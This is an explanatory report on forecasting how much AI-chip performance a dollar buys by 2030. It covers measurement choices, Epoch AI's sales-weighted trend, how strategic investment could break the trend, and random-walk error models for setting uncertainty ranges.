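# Forecasting AI Hardware Price-Performance When Strategic Investment Could Break the Trend

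## What is being forecast and what counts as a break

Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the hardware is mostly specialised chips: graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images, and newer chips that firms such as Google and Amazon make for AI work. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures price-performance in floating-point operations per second per dollar, at 2024 prices. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip that costs 10,000 dollars and performs 100 trillion operations per second therefore provides 10 billion operations per second per dollar. Our World in Data counts only the purchase price of the hardware and excludes the cost of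 electricity, cooling and buildings.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Most forecasts extend a trend like this one, which assumes that the forces behind past progress will stay about as strong. That assumption might fail if a government or a large firm spent heavily on chip technology for reasons other than profit, and computing could then become far cheaper than the trend implies.

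### Value for money and money spent

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, analyses hardware costs by distinguishing between hardware getting better (more operations for the same price) and getting cheaper (the same operations for less). Recently, hardware has mostly got better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two Nvidia chips in constant dollars. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

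Total spending is separate from price-performance, and confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject. Pilz and colleagues write the relation as b = f(i), where i is the investment in dollars, f is the price-performance that converts dollars into computing, and b is the number of operations the money buys. If a dollar buys 100 units of computing, 1 million dollars buys 100 million units and 10 million dollars buys a billion. The second buyer gets ten times the computing at the same price per unit. A rush of buyers may even lower price-performance, since sellers of scarce chips can raise their prices.

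Much of the growth that makes headlines is growth in i. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 3.4 a year for everything else, mainly bigger budgets, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth of the largest machines primarily to a surge in investment, so a record-breaking data centre is, on its own, very little evidence about price-performance.

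The ratio also leaves out better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, it explains a factor of four over that time. A factor of about fifty remains, and the other main cause they name is more efficient algorithms.

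### Growth, doubling and percentiles

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose price-performance starts at 1 at the end of 2025 and grows at an illustrative rate of 40% a year. It reaches 1.40 after one year, then 1.96, 2.74, 3.84 and, at the end of 2030, 5.38. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) for a yearly growth rate g, which at 40% is 2.06 years. The yearly gains grow from 0.40 in the first year to 1.54 in the fifth, so the line bends upward on an ordinary chart. A logarithmic scale spaces equal ratios equally, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On that scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a break appears as a step or a kink.

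To express uncertainty that a single path leaves out, a forecaster could write down 100 equally likely futures and sort them from lowest to highest by their value in 2030. The median is the middle of the list, and the 95th percentile is the value that 95 of the 100 futures do not exceed. In an invented example, the median is 5.4, the 95th percentile is 16 and the 99th percentile is 60. The upper tail is the last few entries, and the hundredth could be any amount above 60.

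Many charts show the price of computing instead, which is 1 divided by price-performance, so the percentiles reverse. The 95th percentile of price-performance is the 5th percentile of price. Work that costs 1 billion dollars in 2025 would cost about 185 million at the median, 62 million at the 95th percentile of price-performance and 17 million at the 99th. These low prices are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart, because 62 million and 17 million both appear close to zero when the axis runs to a billion, although one is nearly four times the other. The average price also differs from 1 divided by the average price-performance. If price-performance is equally likely to end at 2 or at 8, its average is 5, and 1 divided by 5 is 0.20, but the average price is 0.31.

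### Strategic investment

Strategic investment is spending by a government or firm to gain position or security, beyond what near-term profit would justify. The World Bank applies a related idea to public strategic investment funds, which seek economic as well as financial returns and invest where private investors would not, or would only to a limited extent. In the theory of competition, the investor is a firm with a market to protect. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) cover how such a firm will distort its investment to keep a rival out, or to prepare for one it cannot keep out.

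Both versions need a benchmark, which is the amount an investor would spend if they considered only the ordinary return, but nobody observes that amount. A large investment is not necessarily strategic, because a company that puts tens of billions of dollars into data centres may simply expect to earn the money back.

Governments have a motive for strategic investment in AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a belief in Washington that the United States can use chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation to "lock in" a lasting advantage over China. Rhodium considers this belief hubristic, but governments can act on mistaken beliefs. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises a 2020 draft report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra considered how large such an investment might be. She compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme,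 which cost around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She supposed that AI might draw up to 1% of the largest country's GDP for up to five years because it is more valuable economically and strategically.

Her figure, though, is for spending on computing, which is again i, not f. Strategic money can buy more existing chips, or it can fund designs, materials and factories that make chips better value. Large orders may still lower unit costs by giving manufacturers more practice, but this is slower and less certain than funding improvements directly. A programme is a single large strategic investment aimed at AI hardware, with a budget, a start date and a goal.

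### Three ways to leave a trend

A successful programme could affect the trend in several ways. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) distinguishes a change of level, a change of slope and a temporary change of level, among other patterns. It measures each against the counterfactual, which is how the old trend would have continued without the intervention.

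The table applies these three cases to the 40% trend. In the level jump, price-performance triples relative to the trend during 2028 and then grows at the old rate. In the slope change, growth rises to 100% a year after 2027 and stays there. In the temporary deviation, the tripling fades, as it might if a government sold subsidised chips for a year and then wound the subsidy down.

| End of year | Unbroken trend | Level jump | Slope change | Temporary deviation |
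|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 2029 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| 2030 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| 2032 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 62.7 | 10.5 |

At the end of 2028, nobody could distinguish the level jump from the temporary deviation using the numbers alone. At the end of 2030, the level jump and the slope change nearly coincide, but by the end of 2032 the slope change has moved twice as far from the original trend. The difference between those two matters for a plan that runs past 2030, but not for a forecast of 2030 itself.

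Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimate such changes with a regression. For the logarithm of price-performance P, and with time in the last term counted from the break at t₀, it reads:

ln P(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. β₁ is the old growth rate (0.34 in the example, the logarithm of 1.4), β₂ is the jump (1.10, the logarithm of 3) and β₃ is the lasting change in growth (0.36 for the move from 40% to 100%). A temporary deviation needs another term that shrinks to zero over time. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places from January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. They had 59 months of data and knew the date of the break, whereas a forecaster of future hardware has neither a date for the break nor any data from after it.

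They also advise choosing the expected pattern before looking at the outcome, because a pattern chosen to fit the data may only describe chance fluctuation. An apparent change in slope can also come from the AI chip industry's normal move to newer products. In Epoch AI's data, price-performance was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then grew at a rate close to doubling every year. Epoch attributes this change to buyers moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

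AI Impacts, a research group that searched history for discontinuities in progress, describes how it measures them in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It converts each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had grown by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. A jump that only returns a measure to its earlier trend after a stall does not count, even if it makes up for a century without progress.

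On an exponential trend with annual growth rate g, a jump is worth ln(jump) ÷ ln(1 + g) years of normal progress. At 40% growth, a tripling is worth only 3.3 years, and reaching the ten-year threshold would take a 29-fold jump. The faster a technology normally improves, the larger a jump must be to qualify. A programme could therefore cut the cost of computing by two-thirds within a year, which would matter enormously to chip buyers, and still fall far short of the ten-year threshold. Evidence that ten-year discontinuities are rare does little to rule out a tripling.

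### Who uses these forecasts

One use of price-performance forecasts is in modeling AI timelines. Cotra's model estimates, for each future year, the probability that someone can afford the computing needed to train a transformative AI system. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the model multiplies spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic progress, so a tenfold error in operations per dollar produces a tenfold error in the product. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable". *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, starts from about 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and allows for uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten in that starting value.

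Regulators who want to oversee AI through computing need the forecast because price-performance determines who can afford a given amount of computing. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which more actors can train a model of a given performance as costs fall, and a performance effect, in which every actor can do more with the same money. They conclude that overseeing the largest investors in computing helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The length of that time depends partly on how fast hardware price-performance improves. A training run that costs $100 million in 2025 would cost about $19 million in the median future of the invented list and under $2 million at its 99th percentile, not counting any savings from better algorithms.

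Data-centre builders commit money and electricity years ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the number of chips, power and hardware cost of the leading machines to 2030. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. If price-performance tripled shortly after a builder bought $9 billion of chips, a newcomer could buy the same performance for $3 billion.

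For these users, the chance of extreme growth can matter more than the median. A rule or business plan might work as long as price-performance grows less than 20-fold by 2030. Two forecasters could agree on a median of 5.4-fold growth, but if one gives a 1% chance of passing 20-fold and the other gives 5%, they disagree fivefold about the chance of failure. By contrast, the difference between a median of 5.4 and one of 6.5 is only about half a year of progress at 40% annual growth.

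AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence: the importance of planning for one party's decisive advantage arguably depends on how likely a large discontinuity is. AI Impacts thinks such a discontinuity is unlikely. But a firm ordering chips for next year is right to care mostly about the median. A claimed 1% chance is also very hard to check afterwards, which makes it easy to exaggerate.

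### The worked case

The quantity being forecast is M, the price-performance of AI chips at the end of 2030 divided by its value at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the 2025 value at about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. Bit-operations per second are a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, which puts chips with different number formats on one scale. An M of 10 would mean about 14 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar at the end of 2030.

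If recent growth of 49% a year continued, M would be about 7.3. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, raises the possibility of a thousandfold improvement in seven years. That would require a doubling about every eight months and give an M of about 139. Its author admits not knowing how this could happen and relies on a curve that the author says has held for 123 years. This is a weak basis for assigning any particular probability to an M of 139, but it is also no reason to set the probability at zero.

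A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much probability lies far above the median for M, for instance beyond 20 or 50. That probability is hard to estimate because the chip-sales series behind the trend covers only twelve quarters and the programme in question has not yet happened. The forecaster also has to determine whether physics, factories or construction times justify setting an upper limit on M through the end of 2030.

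## Choosing a measure and setting the baseline trend

Published growth rates for AI-chip price-performance range from about 26% to 50% a year, which compounds to a 3- to 7.5-fold improvement over five years. Most of that spread comes from differences in how studies define performance and price, and in which chips they include in the average. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from one study and a starting value from another can be wrong by a factor of two, even before accounting for strategic investment.

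### Peak or achieved performance

Peak performance is the speed on a manufacturer's specification sheet. Long series nearly always use it because it exists for every chip, whereas nobody has run the same test on every chip released since 2007. Real programs run slower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) also note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that NVIDIA calculates peak speed at a boosted clock rate, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. They found that 16-bit operations per dollar on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rose 40.8% a year between 2007 and 2025, while memory bandwidth per dollar (the rate at which data can reach the chip) rose only 7.8% a year.

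That gap suggests that achieved performance should fall further behind peak over time, but a recent comparison found the opposite. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a November 2026 index of inference (running trained models) that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. By that index, capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Useful capacity per unit of peak speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold. One year of data on one kind of work is too little to support a five-year trend, so the forecast of M still uses peak performance.

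### Number format

As a rough rule, halving the number of bits used for each number doubles the operations a chip performs per second, so a switch to shorter numbers appears as progress in a series that always uses the fastest format.

"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang, does this. One version compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the 2016 P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the 2024 B200, a gain of about a thousandfold. Moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four by the rough rule. Sparsity, a mode that speeds up calculations in which half the numbers are zero, accounts for another factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Huang's law implies performance growth of 138% a year, nearly double the 73% they find when they hold the format at 16 bits and allow sparsity throughout.

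The same effect appears in more careful work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the H100 delivers 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, at six times the price. Those figures are consistent only if the comparison uses 8-bit performance for the H100 and 16-bit performance for the P100. With both at 16 bits, the gain is about 8.7 times.

Gains from shorter number formats are also limited. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Epoch thinks there is little or no room left for further gains.

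Epoch's measure of bit-operations, which M uses, removes most of the problem. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones scores 16,000 trillion either way. But the measure doesn't count the gain to a developer who can switch from 16 bits to 8 and get twice the work from the same chip.

### Chip, server or data centre

Chips need servers, cables, cooling and a building. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which has 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip.

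If these extra costs stay at a constant share of the total, they change the level of price-performance but not its growth rate. Their share will probably change, though. Suppose the chips cost 100 and the rest of the server 38. If performance per dollar improves 7.3 times for the chips and only 3 times for everything else, it improves 5.2 times for the whole server. In the data on supercomputers, performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year, which implies that performance per dollar grew only about 26% a year. The comparison is loose because those machines cover different years and formats from the chip series, but it suggests that someone budgeting for a data centre should expect less than M.

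### Which price

NVIDIA rarely publishes a list price for its best chips, and large buyers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped roughly a third of their 102 GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find a precise release price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, using news reports, executives' statements and the value of orders. For the H100, it uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Prices in individual deals can be far from these averages. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that a system of NVIDIA's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 on the international market and 18.5 million yuan, about 4.6 times as much, in China.

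Production cost leaves out the chip designer's profit. Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, whereas Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Rents are the easiest prices to observe, but they also cover electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and they jump whenever chips are scarce.

Comparisons between companies' chips are misleading when they use different kinds of price. Epoch scores each chip's price-performance relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centres, scores 5.88 and NVIDIA's GB300 scores 2.33, so Google's chip looks 2.5 times better value. However, Epoch's price for the v6e is the roughly $4,100 that Google pays Broadcom, which oversees the chip's production. The chip costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make. The GB300's price of $38,000 to $49,000 includes NVIDIA's own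 margin. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026. A v6e sold at that margin would cost about $7,000 and score 3.4. The kind of price therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the gap, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is a difference between the chips.

Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset will switch to the average price across all customers, which could lower the TPUs' scores without any change in the chips. A programme that sold chips at cost would raise measured price-performance with no technical advance. A forecast for 2030 therefore has to specify its price basis in advance. M uses Epoch's 2025 basis, and if Epoch revises its method, the forecaster should recalculate both values in the ratio.

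Adjusting for inflation matters less, since Epoch's growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. Our World in Data explains that no price index exists specifically for AI goods, so it adjusts using general consumer prices, which show what else the money could have bought.

### The average chip that buyers chose

Epoch's 2026 series combines 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter Q it divides all the performance sold by all the money spent:

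performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (bit-operations per second of chip i × units of i sold in Q) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of i sold in Q)

This is an average of the chips' scores, weighted by spending. It rose from about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. The 49% annual growth rate comes from fitting an exponential curve to the twelve quarters, and its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%. Five years of growth at those two rates would multiply price-performance by 4.7 and 12.6, respectively. The interval covers only the average growth rate in this window, and uncertainty about 2030 is wider.

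The curve fits badly because annual growth rose from 6% to roughly 100% when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The table, calculated from Epoch's data, tracks that move.

| Quarter | Share of spending on H100/H200 | Share on Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | Average score (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 21% | 47% | 1.60 |
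| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% | 2.33 |

No individual chip improved much over this time. The GB200 scored 1.72 when it first appeared in the data and 1.76 a year later, a rise due only to inflation, since Epoch holds the chip's dollar price constant. The average rose because buyers moved from chips that score about 1 to chips that score about 2. This ordinary change of generation would look like a break in the trend in late 2024 to a forecaster who saw only the right-hand column. By the end of 2025 the average had almost stopped rising, gaining only 2.5% in the last quarter.

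A change of supplier could produce a similar false break. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending from the GB300 to the v6e in the last quarter of 2025, the average would have risen by 15%, to 2.68. Errors in the sales estimates have mattered less so far. Epoch AI (2026) cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, but restoring the old proportion would move the average for that quarter by less than 2%.

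Between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best value on sale barely improved, while the average more than doubled. The v6e scored 5.68 when it appeared in the third quarter of 2024, and it was still the best chip in the series at the end of 2025, at 5.88. But few buyers could get a v6e at Google's price, so the average is a better guide to what the industry as a whole can afford.

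The choice of number format also affects the trend, because the GB300 took more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Going from 8 bits to 4 should double a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the closely related B300 speeds up about 3.1 times, from 4,500 to 14,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying speed by the number of bits gives 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second at 4 bits and only 36,000 trillion at 8. Epoch's score of 2.33 for the GB300 matches the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits the GB300 would score 1.5, making it worse value than its predecessor, the GB200. Refitting all twelve quarters on that basis lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

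The right rate depends on whether developers use 4-bit arithmetic. IFP, an American think tank, wrote that some developers might use Blackwell's low-precision features in 2026 but found no evidence that any had done so at scale.

### Why the published rates differ

| Source and period | Performance measure | Chips | Growth a year | Multiple in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 24 types, weighted by spending | 49% | 7.3 |
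| The same, GB300 at 8 bits | Bit-operations | 24 types, weighted by spending | 40% | 5.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 41% | 5.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 31% | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 33% | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 40% | 5.3 |
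| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Best value in each month | 26% | 3.2 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Whole machine | Leading AI supercomputers | 26% | 3.2 |

Epoch's 2022 study of 470 GPUs is now mainly of historical interest. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, using 32-bit performance and counting each model once regardless of sales. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch set that faster figure aside because research labs might have spent more on top GPUs over time, which would reflect a change in purchasing rather than faster progress in the hardware. The 2026 series deliberately includes changes in purchasing, which is a large part of why its growth rate is higher. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the forecast is about what engineers can make or what buyers get.

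The two rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues differ because of tensor cores, circuits that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of AI. NVIDIA added them for 16-bit numbers in 2017 and for 32-bit numbers in 2020. The paper counts tensor cores from their introduction, so its trends include a one-off gain from specialisation. Epoch's older work measured them separately. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that 16-bit performance, not divided by price, grew 36% a year, with tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62% for the same quantity. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use release prices without adjusting for inflation, which makes their per-dollar rates a few percentage points lower than in constant dollars.

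The disagreement nearly vanishes at 32 bits, even though the three groups used quite different samples. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that price-performance rises 31% a year, and Epoch AI earlier gave 30% for leading AI chips. Another study that they discuss, by Baily and colleagues, finds that the price of a unit of computing fell about 24% a year, which is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in price-performance (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32).

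### Prices in 2026

Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Newer evidence mostly covers rents, which have risen steeply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in the price of one-year H100 rentals. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) relays NVIDIA's November claim that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents were more than 60% above their level at launch. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300.

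The size of the rise in rents is uncertain, especially for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn Data figures, relayed by an investment firm, that show B200 rents up 120% since January. Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) show a rise of less than 20%, from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. The two sources are much closer for the H100, at 35% and roughly 50%. A changing mix of listings can distort such figures. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in about two years, but the group includes both the B300 and a gaming card, and its listings change from month to month.

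A 40% higher rent means 29% less computing per dollar from the same chip, so price-performance measured by rents fell in 2026 for a customer who stayed with an H100. That drop reflects a shortage, which can end well before 2030.

Purchase prices are harder to find. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a card outside Epoch's 24, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000, amid a shortage of memory chips. NVIDIA's overall margin is not evidence that the company raised prices faster than its costs. The margin slipped to 74.8% in the quarter to October, and NVIDIA expected 71 to 72% in the next quarter as shipments of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, increased.

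Rubin already brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, a little under a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. Blackwell had a similar share of spending at the end of 2024, just before it came to dominate the market and raised the average. Epoch's series should rise steeply again in 2027 if Rubin also offers more performance per dollar, which depends on prices that its buyers have not disclosed.

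### The baseline for the worked case

Two growth rates are credible baselines for M, and Epoch publishes both. The fit to its sales-weighted series gives 49% a year, which makes M 7.3. Its November 2026 overview reports a doubling every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. That is 32% a year, which makes M 4.0.

The 7.3 figure is supported by its use of the sales-weighted series, on which M is defined, and by its focus on the period since 2023, in which AI became the main business of the largest chip designer. For that rate to last, new generations would have to keep replacing old ones quickly, and either developers would have to make real use of 4-bit arithmetic or designers would have to find a gain of similar size. A continued move towards chips that Google and Amazon buy at procurement cost would also help. The starting point is a small problem, because the last quarter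 of 2025 lies 9% above the fitted curve. The curve therefore reaches only 6.8 times the actual 2025 value by the end of 2030.

More than a decade of data supports 4.0, while the alternative rests on three years that contain a single change of generation. Some of the improvement over the longer period came from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Those gains are largely used up, so even 4.0 assumes that designers find new ones. It is the better choice if Blackwell's arrival looks like a one-off, or if the memory shortage seems likely to keep purchase prices high for years.

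Neither case is strong enough to dismiss the other, so the worked case sets the median of M at 5.4, the geometric mean of the two values. It uses a geometric mean because the uncertainty is about a multiplying factor. This median corresponds to growth of 40% a year and about 7.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar at the end of 2030. The 8-bit version of Epoch's series gives almost the same figure, and the 16-bit rate for NVIDIA's GPUs gives 5.5. These estimates use many of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, but it does show that the median doesn't depend on counting the GB300 at 4 bits.

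## Turning the trend into a probability distribution

The baseline median for M is 5.4. The interval around Epoch AI's growth rate is too narrow to use as the spread around that median, because it doesn't account for what happens to chips and prices after 2025. The method below, which its developers tested on 53 technologies, gives a 90% range of about 1.1 to 26.

### Why a fitted line gives narrow error bars

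In an ordinary regression, each observation equals the trend plus an independent error. If a shortage leaves price-performance 20% below the line in 2026, the expected value for 2027 is still on the line. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a university teaching note, shows that if the forecaster knows the true line, the variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) is the same at every horizon, so the error bars for 2040 are as wide as those for 2026. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the slope, which widens the bars, but only very slowly, as Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model*.

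In a random walk with drift, the same shortage has a lasting effect. Each year the logarithm of price-performance changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Shocks therefore accumulate, because nothing pulls the series back to an earlier line. After h years, the forecast error is the sum of h shocks, and its variance is h times that of a single shock. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the error bars are √h times as wide. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 in logarithms, both models give a 95% interval one year ahead that reaches a factor of 1.8 either side of the median. Five years ahead, the factor is still 1.8 for the trend line but 3.7 for the random walk.

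Both kinds of shock probably affect chips. The memory shortage of 2026 could fade, whereas a chip generation that arrives a year late may delay every generation after it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that the random walk predicted technology costs more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons. Most of the paper's cost records were too short to test directly whether shocks persist, so the case for the random walk rests mainly on its forecasting accuracy.

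### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond write the model in terms of cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of unit cost. For chips, unit cost is the cost of a fixed amount of computing, so y is the logarithm of price-performance with the sign reversed. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is −0.34 when price-performance grows 40% a year. The noise in year t, n(t), is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. If K is 0.3 and average growth is 40%, then in about two years out of three price-performance grows by between 4% and 89%.

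The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the m yearly changes on record. The intermediate observations cancel out, so the average equals (latest y − first y) ÷ m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest observation. The result is a forecast of the median cost, which converts directly into a median for price-performance.

The forecast error has two parts:

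error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake about the drift in each of τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m. The future shocks are independent of each other, so their variances add up to K²τ. They are also independent of the past shocks that distorted the drift estimate, so the two parts can simply be added:

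error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With nine yearly changes and a five-year horizon, the bracket is 5 + 25/9, or 7.8. About 64% of the variance comes from future shocks and 36% from not knowing the true drift. More data would reduce only the variance from drift. That variance also grows faster with the horizon, and it exceeds the variance from shocks when the horizon is longer than the record.

The forecaster also has to estimate the formula's K from the same m changes. In a short record, the changes can vary less than usual by chance, which makes the estimate of K too low and an ordinary forecast error look very large relative to it. Dividing a normally distributed error by an estimated K produces Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has more probability in the tails. With nine changes, the 95th percentile moves from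 1.64 to 1.86 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th from 2.33 to 2.90. These shifts are modest on a logarithmic scale but large for M. With K at 0.3 and a five-year horizon, they raise the 99th percentile from 7 to 11 times the median.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

So far each year's shock has been independent of the last, but cost records often show runs of good or bad years. Part of the reason may be the way statisticians compile them. A yearly figure is often an average over the year, so a fall in cost in October affects the averages for two years. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over:

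y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so K² equals (1 + θ²) times the variance of v. The forecaster keeps the same median forecast and replaces the bracket τ + τ²/m, here called A, with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)A] ÷ (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this equals A. A positive θ widens the forecast because a bad year tends to be followed by another, so the two are less likely to cancel. A θ of 0.63 best matched Farmer and Lafond's data. With that value, nine observations and a five-year horizon, the bracket rises from 7.8 to 13.1.

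θ is hard to estimate precisely. Farmer and Lafond got 0.25 by estimating it separately for each technology and taking a weighted average, but 0.63 by searching for the value that made the model's predicted errors as large as the real ones. The gap suggests that the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model, and they acknowledge that θ probably isn't the same for every technology.

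### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each past year, they estimated the drift and K from only the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs for every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could compare with what happened.

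A forecast error of 0.5 in log cost is large for beer but small for DNA sequencing, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K and by the square root of the corrected bracket. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Because many of the forecasts overlap, they judged the fit by simulating thousands of datasets with the same structure.

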